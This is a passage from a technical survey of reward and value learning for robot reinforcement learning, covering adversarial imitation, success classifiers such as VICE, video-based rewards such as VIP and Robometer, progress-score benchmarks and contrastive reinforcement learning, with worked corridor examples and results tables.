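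Several later studies found that AIRL rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside the loop. They also object that decomposability is too restrictive and hard to check, and propose another condition. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between the $n$ states under the expert's policy, and $I$ the identity matrix. They argue that the reward is determined up to a constant if

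$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I) = n-1,$$

and prove that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. However, the two rooms with random buttons meet it as well, and there the reward cannot be recovered. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which removes the differences between actions that could have revealed the reward.

Their experiments are more convincing. They learned rewards with PPO, which trains on fresh experience, or with SAC, which also reuses old experience. They then trained new agents on these rewards in altered mazes and with altered ants, including one whose legs were twice as long. In all five tests, new agents trained with SAC on rewards learned with PPO did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. Unstable training may therefore partly explain the poor results in earlier studies.

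*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error when a learned reward is used in a new environment. The reward contains errors because the demonstrations are limited, and the agent's estimates of future returns contain errors because it has limited experience of the new dynamics. The paper argues for taking the new environment into account while learning the reward, whereas the usual approach estimates the reward first and then treats it as fixed.

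### Irrelevant details

So far the discriminator has had to rely on differences in behaviour. When its input is camera images, it can also use the lighting, the robot's colour or the position of an object irrelevant to the task. These details become more useful as the agent improves, because the differences in behaviour disappear.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to lift a red block while two irrelevant blocks lay nearby. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration without using the robot's behaviour. When the researchers started the agent's training episodes from the same block positions, GAIL did much better, which supports this explanation.

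TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each episode as a test. The robot has done almost nothing by then, so only irrelevant details can distinguish the expert's frames from the agent's. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the training loss on them so that the discriminator unlearns those details. TRAIL also ends an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps most successful behaviour out of the agent's data, so the discriminator can still treat success as a sign of the expert.

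The table compares TRAIL with a version of GAIL that also stops episodes early. The highest possible score is 200. Image variation means random changes to the brightness, cropping and other properties of the discriminator's input.

| Task | Image variation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift a block | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift a block with two others nearby | Yes | 30 | 180 |
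| Lift a block with two others nearby | No | 5 | 10 |

TRAIL made a large difference when there were irrelevant blocks, but only when combined with image variation. TRAIL's discriminator gave 25 demonstrations it had not seen in training scores close to those of the training demonstrations, while GAIL's discriminator classified the new ones as the agent's. TRAIL depends on finding frames that contain no task behaviour, so it may miss an irrelevant difference that appears only later in an episode.

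Success at imitation is also weak evidence that the discriminator has learned a good reward. Żołna and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame of their own, which doesn't distinguish an agent's better actions from its worse ones. These agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task, presumably helped by the expert's recordings in their training data, but they learned nothing when the extra blocks were present.

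### Good behaviour with the wrong label

The early stopping in TRAIL addresses a second problem, which is that the agent's successes enter the training data as negative examples. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argue that the agent's behaviour should count as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures.

Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the agent's states come from successes and look like the expert's. The average loss over the agent's states is then $\eta$ times the average over successes plus $1-\eta$ times the average over failures. The expert's states can stand in for the successes, so the program can estimate the failures' share of the loss without knowing which attempts failed:

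$$F = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[\log(1-D)\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log(1-D)\right].$$

The full loss adds the usual term for the expert, $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D]$.

The estimate $F$ also helps to detect memorisation, because the true loss it estimates can never be negative. Let $\eta$ be 0.5. If the discriminator gives every expert state 0.99 and every agent state 0.01, then $F \approx 0.01 - 2.30 = -2.29$. If it still gives every expert state 0.99, but gives 0.99 to the successful half of the agent's states and 0.01 to the rest, $F$ is about 0.005. When $F$ falls too far below zero, the program reverses the update on this part of the loss.

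Xu and Denil tested the method on simulated robots with image-based rewards. The method nearly matched the expert at lifting an object, and learned faster than GAIL with image variation. On the harder task of stacking cubes, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified more unseen expert demonstrations as failures, while the new discriminator continued to recognise them.

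The method needs a value for $\eta$, and the discriminator classifies everything as failure if it is too low and everything as success if it is too high. Xu and Denil found 0.5 by trial and error and kept it fixed, although the true fraction rises as the agent improves. The correction also does not guarantee a reusable reward. Minimising the full loss with unlimited data gives $D = \eta\,p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{agent}}$ wherever this is at most 1, so with $\eta$ fixed at 0.5, the discriminator's output is again 0.5 everywhere once the agent matches the expert.

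They also used the same loss to protect rewards learned from labelled examples. The discriminator learns which states resemble the labelled ones, and the program sets the reward to zero for all other states. Without this check, one agent got high predicted rewards by blocking the camera's view of the cubes it was supposed to stack.

### Rewards that do not depend on the agent

Researchers still use adversarial imitation to make humanoid robots move naturally. The discriminator usually supplies a reward for style, and a separate reward describes the task. *ADP* (2026) trains its discriminator alongside the walking policy. *SkillX* (2026), which teaches robots football, uses a separate discriminator for each skill because a shared one can give ambiguous guidance.

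Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *SMP* that discriminators of this kind, with few exceptions, need retraining for every new controller. They instead train a generative model on the recorded movements alone, freeze it, and use it as a reward for many tasks. A single model trained on 100 styles of movement can supply a separate reward for each style without further training or access to the recordings.

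This reward cannot become flat as the agent improves, because the agent's behaviour is not used to train it. But it measures how typical a movement is of the recordings, which may reveal little about the expert's goal. The expert in the corridor spends equal time in cells 0 to 3, so a reward based on how often the expert visits each cell would be the same in all four.

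## Rewards learned from examples of success and from video

A designer who cares only about the result can show the agent examples of the finished job instead of an expert's behaviour. For example, a program can learn to recognise a closed drawer from a few photographs, without anyone knowing how a robot arm should close one. Video is another source that is easy to obtain, and a recording of a person at work shows both the result and the order of the steps that led to it.

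### Recognising success

The obvious method is to train a classifier to separate examples of success from other states and use its output as the reward. The hard part is choosing the other states. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier, just as it can exploit a badly designed reward.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cylinder onto a target, and the negative examples come from an arm that moved at random and hardly ever touched the cylinder. The classifier can separate successes from negatives by checking whether the cylinder has left its starting place, so it also counts a cylinder on the floor as a success. Training doesn't correct this mistake because no training image shows a cylinder on the floor, and an agent that maximises the score may well learn to push it there. The classifier estimates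 a density ratio reliably only where it has data, and optimisation drives the agent out of that region.

VICE, the method of Fu, Singh and colleagues, takes its negatives from the current policy and keeps retraining the classifier. If the agent now spends 90 per cent of its time with the cylinder on the floor, pictures of this make up 90 per cent of the negatives and none of the positives, so the best classifier gives them 0. The scores of real successes fall much less. If all successes are treated as alike, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a success $1/(1+0.5) \approx 0.67$ when half of the agent's states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. Pictures of the cylinder on the floor still score 0 as long as the agent sometimes ends up there. VICE also builds the policy's action probabilities into the classifier, as AIRL does, so that the learned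 score stays informative once the agent succeeds.

The learned score is the logarithm of the probability $p$ that an event, here success, occurs at a given step. The designer then chooses what the agent should aim for. If the event should occur at every step, the log-probabilities add up like ordinary rewards. If once is enough, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \log\left(p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]\right),$$

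where $V(s')$ is the logarithm of the probability that the event occurs from $s'$ onwards. Take one plan with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 at its two steps, and another with 0.9 and 0.1. The first is better if success must hold throughout (0.25 against 0.09), and the second is better if once is enough (0.91 against 0.75). In a simulated throwing task, both aims left the block about equally far from the target on average, but the block's closest approach was 0.25 under "once" and 0.36 under "always".

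The next table gives the final distance to the goal under the "once" aim, averaged over five runs. The fixed classifier used negatives from a random policy. In the last column, the agent received a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze, from images | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
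| Arm pushing a cylinder, from images | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up farther from its goal than the 3 metres at which it started. The researchers measured only distances, so we can't tell whether it had found a false success or learned nothing. The maze result is weak evidence because the difference between the two methods was about as large as the variation between runs. On the pushing task, VICE beat even the true reward, probably because its score gives partial credit to states that resemble success, while the true reward gives no signal until the cylinder reaches its goal.

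VICE used between 500 and 10,000 examples of success per task. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) needed only five in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*. They first trained a network on successes and failures from many earlier tasks to find starting parameters that a small update on a few successes would turn into a good classifier for a new task. A robot could then rearrange objects on a table after seeing five pictures of the desired arrangement. The classifier stayed fixed while the agent acted, so they guarded against false successes by setting the reward to 0 whenever the classifier's output fell below a threshold. This also removed the partial credit that helped VICE.

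### Learning from the order of frames

Video can supply partial credit more systematically, since frames near the end of a successful recording usually show more of the job done. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used time mainly to learn which visual details matter. Two people film the same activity with separate phones. A network $f$ turns each frame into a short list of numbers, its *embedding*, and training enforces

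$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2.$$

The frames $x^a$ and $x^p$ show the same moment from the two cameras, $x^n$ shows a nearby moment in the same recording, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Because $x^a$ and $x^p$ look different but must get similar embeddings, the network has to ignore the viewpoint and background. It also has to detect small changes, such as the level of liquid in a cup, since $x^n$ must get a different embedding even though it looks almost the same as $x^a$.

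The reward at time $t$ is higher the closer the robot's frame is to frame $t$ of a single human demonstration. Sermanet and colleagues trained the network on about an hour of film, including 20 minutes of robot arms, and then showed a robot one video of a person pouring liquid. After about 100 attempts, the robot reliably poured beads into a cup. It failed when the researchers trained the network on the same film without matching the two cameras. Because the reward depends on the demonstration's timing, a robot that makes every movement correctly but two seconds late would score badly. The loss separates moments from one another but doesn't rank them by how near they are to the goal.

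### A value used as a reward

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) adds that notion. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) starts from a goal-reaching problem whose goal is a picture $g$. Every frame $o$ other than $g$ has a reward of −1, and $g$ has a reward of 0. The value of a frame is then minus the discounted number of steps left. For the corridor with cell 4 as the goal, the values of cells 0 to 4 are −3.44, −2.71, −1.9, −1 and 0.

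Learning such a value normally requires a record of the actions, which films of people do not contain. Ma and colleagues avoid this with *Fenchel duality*, a technique that turns one optimisation problem into another with the same solution value. They begin with the problem of finding the best policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour. If the dynamics are deterministic, the dual problem is to find a value function by solving

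$$\min_V\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(o_0;g)\right] + \log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(r(o,g)+\gamma V(o';g)-V(o;g)\right)\right],$$

where $o_0$ is the first frame of a clip, and $o$ and $o'$ are successive frames. No action appears anywhere. The first term pushes values down, and the second pushes a frame's value back up when it is lower than the next frame implies.

They do not train a separate network for $V$. They set

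$$V(o;g) = -\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|,$$

so the distance between two embeddings stands for the time between two frames, and training changes only the embedding $\phi$. In practice, the loss pulls the first and last frames of a clip together and reduces the one-step errors in between. This reverses the usual contrast over time, in which frames close together in time are the positives. Here the positive is the frame farthest from the goal. The middle frames still end up in the right order, because each must be about one step farther from the goal than the next.

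To train a robot, Ma and colleagues turn this value into a reward by taking the difference between successive frames:

$$R(o,o') = V(o';g)-V(o;g) = (1-\gamma)V(o';g) + \left[\gamma V(o';g)-V(o;g)\right].$$

The reward for a step is the amount by which it shortens the distance to the goal picture. The expression in square brackets is a potential-based shaping term, so the reward has the same optimal policies as $(1-\gamma)V(o';g)$, which is higher when the observation is closer to the goal in the embedding. Ma and colleagues write that the shaping term preserves the optimal policy. This is true relative to that distance reward, but it does not guarantee that the policy is best for the task a person had in mind.

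With exact values and deterministic dynamics, the advantage of a step that does not start at the goal is $A = -1+\gamma V(o';g)-V(o;g)$, and substituting this gives

$$R = A + 1 + (1-\gamma)V(o';g).$$

If $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the goal is not too far away, the last term is small and the reward is nearly the advantage plus a constant. In the corridor, the four steps to the right earn 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and going left from cell 3 earns −0.9. An agent could choose actions from these rewards without planning. The learned distances are less reliable because they come from the movements of human hands, and a robot may need to take a different route. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so an agent can also earn a high total by ending on any picture that the network wrongly places near the goal.

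Ma and colleagues trained VIP on everyday first-person videos, with no robot data, and tested it on 12 simulated kitchen tasks seen from three angles. A planner sampled action sequences, tried them in the simulator and favoured those with high rewards. With VIP's rewards, it succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and 44 per cent when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other pre-trained networks, more search often made the results worse, apparently because the planner found sequences that exploited errors in the rewards faster than it found sequences that solved the tasks. One of these networks, R3M, had learned from the same videos with an ordinary time-contrastive loss and text descriptions.

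On a real robot, the researchers used about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They trained the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher immediate rewards. It succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 32.5 per cent for equal weights and 37.5 per cent for weights based on R3M, though there were only ten attempts per task. Weighting actions by an ordinary immediate reward would neglect the preparatory ones. The method probably works here because VIP's reward is a difference in value, which already takes the rest of the task into account. When the researchers trained VIP's features on the demonstrations alone, without pre-training, the robot failed every time.

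### Adding failures and comparisons

Recent reward models estimate progress more directly. In March, *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that takes a written instruction and a video and gives every frame a progress score. For a successful recording of length $T$, the training target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. Failed attempts have no such label, because progress in them may rise and fall. Earlier models of this kind therefore made little use of failures, even though most of an agent's attempts fail while it is learning.

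Robometer gets around this by also learning from pairs of videos. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}.$$

The first term compares predicted progress with $t/T$, the second trains the model to pick the better of two videos, and the third trains it to recognise the final frame of a successful recording. The program creates three kinds of pairs without asking anyone for a judgement:

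- A success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances.
- Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The other video gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- A normal clip and a rewound one, which plays forwards and then backwards, or backwards all the way. The progress targets fall during the reversed part.

The preference term trains a separate output that compares the two videos, so it influences the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. A Bradley–Terry loss would instead compare the progress scores themselves.

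The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as films of people. To test the model, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions and removed parts of the method in turn:

| Version | Correlation with time, successes only | Agreement with true ranking | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
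| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Same, with a smaller network that lacks vision-language pre-training | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The ranking column gives Kendall's tau between the final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Adding comparisons and failures doubled this agreement but hardly changed the correlation with time, so a high correlation with time is little evidence that a model can recognise failure.

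A general-purpose robot policy succeeded at a single-stage task 20 per cent of the time. After at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent using RoboReward, an earlier model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. On a two-stage task, the policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time with Robometer and 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each rate comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained another robot on a fixed set of good and bad recordings, Robometer worked best with the lowest discount factor they tried, 0.9. A lower discount factor gives less weight to later rewards, which matter less when the score registers progress immediately.

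### Five questions under one name

Robometer has three outputs, and researchers have called each kind a reward. In a November survey of 114 such methods for robots, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort them by the question that their output answers. The differences show up when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot drops a cup halfway to a shelf but can easily pick it up again:

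| Kind of output | Question | Correct response to the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Still "not done" |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | The score falls |
| Relative | Which attempt is better? | A similar attempt without the drop wins |
| Temporal value | How much time is left, or what return can the agent still expect? | The time left rises, but the expected return may hardly change |

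Models in the fifth group, such as Robometer, give several of these outputs. The survey classes VIP as a measure of progress, although it was derived as a value. Expected return also depends on which policy acts from that point on, since a clumsy one may never pick up the cup. A program that ends an attempt whenever the expected return is high will stop before the cup is on the shelf. A program that penalises every fall in progress may discourage a necessary step back, such as letting go of the cup to get a better grip.

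### What the scores follow

In successful recordings, time passes and the task advances together, so a model can get good results by tracking either. Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark to separate them, using 1,117 videos of learned policies carrying out 52 tasks on five types of real robot. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone. A program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task, which falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. Four sets of videos concentrate on the difficult cases:

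- The robot makes the right movements without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- It handles an object well but chooses the wrong object or destination.
- It achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera does not show the decisive part of the scene.

They tested 27 evaluators, of which 19 were specialised reward models and most of the rest were general-purpose models. The main test uses pairs of frames one second apart where the true task score changed, and checks whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. Falls are the informative cases, because only about a tenth of the 17,381 changes were falls and an evaluator whose score always rose would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

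These are the results for a clock that ignores the video, for four specialised models including Robometer and RoboReward, and for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which saw each whole video at once:

| Evaluator | Correlation with time, successes only | Agreement with true ranking | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
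| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

No evaluator detected falls reliably. Those that caught many also raised many false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it predicted a fall, but it missed three quarters of the falls. Many papers report correlation with time as evidence of quality, and the clock had the highest correlation.

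The final scores were much better. When Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the 10 per cent of attempts that Robometer scored highest, all were complete successes, compared with 47 per cent of attempts chosen at random. RoboReward reached 93 per cent on this test, although it missed nearly every fall. A model can therefore choose good recordings to learn from even if it judges single steps poorly.

They also checked whether each evaluator's output correlated more with elapsed time or with the state of the task, using 131 attempts in which the task score fell at some point or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more with time on most of these attempts. Robometer's output did so on 75 per cent of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39 per cent. The tendency is slight, because the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

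Training on $t/T$ probably contributes to this. Rewound videos are meant to correct it, but as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, a real dropped object falls forwards in time. A model can learn to recognise film played backwards without learning what a drop looks like. Robometer seems to have learned more than that, since it detected 55 per cent of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved, far above its overall rate of predicting falls, though these came from only seven attempts. Wrong destinations were harder to detect, and no evaluator caught more than half of them, because the movement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction.

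Hiding the decisive part of the scene made nearly every evaluator perform worse, and none had a way to indicate that too little was visible. When general-purpose models compared two frames that showed nothing relevant, most still usually reported progress on the task.

### Training on a progress score

An agent that optimises one of these scores will encounter its errors more often than someone who uses it to sort recordings. Any part of a score that tracks elapsed time rewards every action equally, so the agent learns nothing from it, and any part that tracks movement rewards carrying the wrong object to the wrong place. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment, *CriticHack*, in which training against a frozen learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of failures with the wrong object.

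The way the score is turned into reward also matters, even if the score is perfect. If the reward for entering cell $k$ of the corridor were $k/4$, the fraction of the way covered, an agent in cell 3 would again gain more by shuttling back and forth forever (about 6.2) than by finishing (1). If the reward is only the change in the score, as in VIP, finishing is better (0.25, against −0.13 for shuttling).

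A designer with a trustworthy signal of success can use the progress score only as a shaping potential, so that errors in the score do not change which policies are optimal. If the model scores a whole video, the state must include everything in the video so far for this to hold. The guarantee does not cover errors in a learned success signal.

Robometer's gains show that imperfect scores can be useful. In those experiments the policy could already do the task some of the time and trained for less than an hour, so it had little opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes. VIP's real robot had even less, since it only reweighted actions that people had demonstrated. Longer training against a frozen reward model brings back the problem of the fixed classifier, whose mistakes the policy can learn to exploit. VICE's remedy, adding the agent's latest behaviour to the negative examples, would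 require retraining the reward model as the agent learns. Liang, Lin and colleagues recommend starting with uses that optimise the score less heavily, such as choosing between candidate actions and rejecting behaviour known to be bad, and leaving full policy optimisation until last.

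## Value functions learned directly by contrast

VIP learned a value from video and then turned it back into a reward. *Contrastive reinforcement learning*, the 2022 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, uses the value itself to choose actions. It needs no judge, expert or examples of success, because the positive examples come from the agent's own recordings. Any state the agent reached after an action is one that the action can lead to, so it can serve as a positive example for that action.

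### Later states against random states

The agent receives a goal at the start of each attempt, usually a state to reach. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent pursues its goals with the current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program picks a stored state $s$ and action $a$ and draws a random delay. A delay of $h$ steps has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$. The state that the agent reached $h$ steps later is the positive example.
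3. The program draws negatives in the same way from the futures of other stored actions. A classifier, the *critic*, learns to tell the two kinds apart.
4. The program adjusts a second network, the actor, so that its actions get higher scores from the critic. The goals for this step are random stored states.

The average delay is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for the discount factor of 0.99 that Eysenbach and colleagues used. Their critic encodes the state and action as one vector of 64 numbers and the goal as another, and the score is their inner product. A batch of 256 actions and their 256 future states therefore gives 256 positive pairs and 65,280 negative pairs with little extra computation.

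The proof that this score is a value takes two steps. First, suppose the agent earns $1-\gamma$ whenever it enters the goal $g$ or stays there. The value of an action is then

$$Q_g^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}\,P^\pi(s_{t+h}=g \mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a) = p^+(g \mid s,a),$$

where $p^+(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a positive example drawn for $s$ and $a$ is $g$. Second, the best score for a classifier is the logarithm of a density ratio, so

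$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p^+(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log Q_g^\pi(s,a) - \log p(g),$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ as a negative. This last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest $Q$. Using many negatives per positive subtracts another constant, which changes nothing.

In the corridor, let cell 4 be the goal, and let the agent stay there once it arrives. An agent that goes right from cell 2 and keeps going right is in cell 4 from the second step on. A random delay is at least two steps with probability 0.9, so $Q$ is 0.9. If the agent first goes left and then always right, it arrives on the fourth step, and $Q$ is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. These are the optimal values from the original corridor. If the agent tosses a coin after its first step, the values are different:

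| Behaviour after the first step | $Q$ of "right" | $Q$ of "left" | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.21 |
| Coin toss | 0.641 | 0.302 | 0.75 |

The second row is far from optimal, but the choice is the same. The difference in score is larger because a wrong step sets a wandering agent back more.

Poor data can also lead to the wrong choice, as happened with the coin-tosser in the corridor with a second exit. The agent then has to collect new data with its improved policy and retrain the critic.

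The data also mix attempts at different goals. Suppose half of the attempts aim for cell 4 and half for cell 0, and the agent walks straight to each. Every recorded attempt that steps left from cell 2 then ends in cell 0, so the critic estimates that going left has no chance of leading to cell 4, although an agent that turned round would get 0.729. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the policy improves, but their proof assumes a finite table of states and actions and a perfect critic. It also requires discarding trajectories that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been aiming for the goal it actually reached. In tests this filter sometimes reduced performance, so they left it out of their main experiments.

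### The first experiments

The 2022 experiments were small by current standards. The hardest task that gave the agent exact positions instead of images was moving a block from one bin to another, and only the contrastive method solved it. With images, the contrastive method succeeded less than half of the time on this task and on pushing a puck, while the other methods tested made no progress on either. One trained policy pushed an object successfully in 78 per cent of trials, but in none after the researchers changed the colour of the table.

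Eysenbach and colleagues also tried a version that learns from a fixed set of recordings of a simulated four-legged robot walking through mazes. It adds a term that keeps the actor close to the recorded actions. The table gives success rates in per cent. The second column is for a policy that copies the actions of trajectories that reached the goal, and IQL is a temporal-difference method.

| Recordings | Copying | IQL | Contrastive |
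|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 65.4 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| Small maze, varied goals | 60.9 | 62.2 | 77.6 |
| Medium maze | 58.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Medium maze, varied goals | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Large maze | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| Large maze, varied goals | 36.9 | 47.5 | 54.1 |

The comparison with IQL is not quite even, because the contrastive method treats every later state as a goal that the agent reached and IQL does not. Behavioral cloning also treats later states this way, but it did worse than the contrastive method on all six datasets, so the critic seems to improve performance.

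Predicting the future state directly worked better than the contrastive method on one task, where the goal was just a position in a maze. On a pushing task, the researchers described the goal with more and more numbers, and the contrastive method overtook direct prediction when the description reached four numbers. This fits the usual argument for contrast, that telling two sources apart is easier than modelling either.

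### Learning about a policy that nobody has run

Contrastive reinforcement learning grew out of *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020), which addressed a problem in goal-reaching with continuous states. If the agent earns a reward only for hitting the goal exactly, the chance of doing so is usually zero, and so is $Q$ for every action. Earlier methods avoided this by relabelling, which means treating a state the agent had reached as if it had been the goal. The resulting $Q$ is not the expected return. It cannot be a probability density either, because it lies between 0 and 1, while a density can exceed 1 (on an interval of length 0.5, it averages 2). *C-Learning* instead trains a classifier to separate future states from random ones, which estimates a well-defined quantity.

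In its simplest form, C-learning trains this classifier on what actually followed each action, which is what the 2022 method does. Its main version can also evaluate a new policy from old recordings. It uses a recursion:

$$p^+_\pi(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(g \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\left[p^+_\pi(g \mid s',a')\right].$$

For the first term, the program uses the recorded next state as a positive example. The second term depends on future states that the new policy would reach, which the data doesn't record. The program therefore takes random states and weights each by the critic's estimate of the density ratio, $e^{f(s',a',g)}$, where the new policy chooses $a'$. If the critic estimates that a state is five times likelier than average to follow the next step, the state counts as five positive examples before discounting.

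C-learning can in principle find the values for always going right, 0.9 and 0.729, from the coin-tosser's recordings alone. But errors can accumulate, as in other temporal-difference learning. When Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022, C-learning did better on three tasks and worse on others. A method that added the two losses together was consistently among the best.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) applies the recursion to examples of success, using a classifier that takes no goal as input. The examples are positives with weight $1-\gamma$, and every recorded step counts partly as a positive, in proportion to the classifier's odds at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy that always goes right, the odds in the corridor fall by a tenth for each step further from the exit. The classifier estimates the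 chance of future success, so its output is already a value. VICE could start from the same examples, but its classifier estimates whether a state is a success now, so a reinforcement learning algorithm is still needed to find the actions that lead there.

### How much reinforcement learning is left

As Eysenbach and colleagues note, a finished critic needs no further reinforcement learning, but their full method alternates between training a critic, training an actor and collecting new data, as most reinforcement learning algorithms for robots do. On a fixed set of recordings, the method performs only one round of policy improvement. It needs no hand-written reward and, unlike C-learning, no temporal-difference targets.

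Morisse (2024), in *Analyzing and Simplifying Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether the actor is necessary. The task was to move a point through a spiral maze, with 500 random pairs of start and goal. Morisse trained the method as usual, then discarded the actor and picked the action with the highest score from a grid of 81:

| How the agent chose actions | Success rate |
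|---|---|
| At random | 44% |
| Highest score, always | 69% |
| Highest score, with 5% random moves | 77% |
| Highest score, with 10% random moves | 80% |
| Trained actor | 80% |

The critic alone was enough, as long as the agent made some random moves to free itself when it got stuck. The actor often chose an action that pointed in a quite different direction from the one the critic scored highest, so the actor had not simply learned to pick the highest-scoring action.

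Morisse also trained the method from the start without an actor. With a grid of 25 actions, the success rate was 84 per cent and training took about 40 per cent less time, but the agent took five times as long to act. The success rate was 57 per cent with 9 actions and 66 per cent with 81. The drop at 81 is odd, since a finer grid contains better actions, but it may also contain more actions that the critic overrates. The maze is an easy test because random movement succeeds nearly half the time and an action consists of two numbers. On a real robot arm, a grid would contain far too many actions, so an actor is hard to avoid.

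### An offset that depends on the action

Eysenbach and colleagues also describe a variant that uses InfoNCE. Because that loss compares goals only for the same state and action, the best score is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p^+(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} - \log c(s,a),$$

where $c$ can be any positive function. In the corridor, the coin-tosser's data make the score of going right from cell 2 higher than that of going left by 0.75. Adding 1 to every score for going left, whatever the goal, would not change the loss at all, but the agent would then go left. A critic can therefore fit the data perfectly and still choose the wrong action.

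Their remedy is a small penalty on

$$\left(\log\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}\right)^2,$$

where the $g_j$ are random goals. The density ratio averages 1 over random goals for every state and action, so without an offset this sum would be about the same for all of them. The penalty pulls the sums to a common level and so makes the offsets nearly equal.

Another remedy is to reverse the comparison. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) hold the future state fixed and train the critic to identify the state and action that led to it. The loss then leaves an offset that depends only on the goal, so the offset cannot affect the choice of action.

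### When an episode ends in failure

A fall or collision often ends an episode, leaving no later states to sample. The usual program draws its positive examples from the states before the failure. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this makes dangerous actions look too good.

Suppose two actions both bring a robot to its goal on the next step. After the first action, the robot stays there. After the second, it stays for one more step and then falls. The program rescales the two steps before the fall as if they were the whole future, so every positive example for either action is the goal, and both actions get the same score. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 1 and the second only $1-0.99^2 \approx 0.02$.

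Li and colleagues call the missing factor the *survival mass*, $Z(s,a)$. It is the probability that the robot has not yet failed after a random delay, and the true value is

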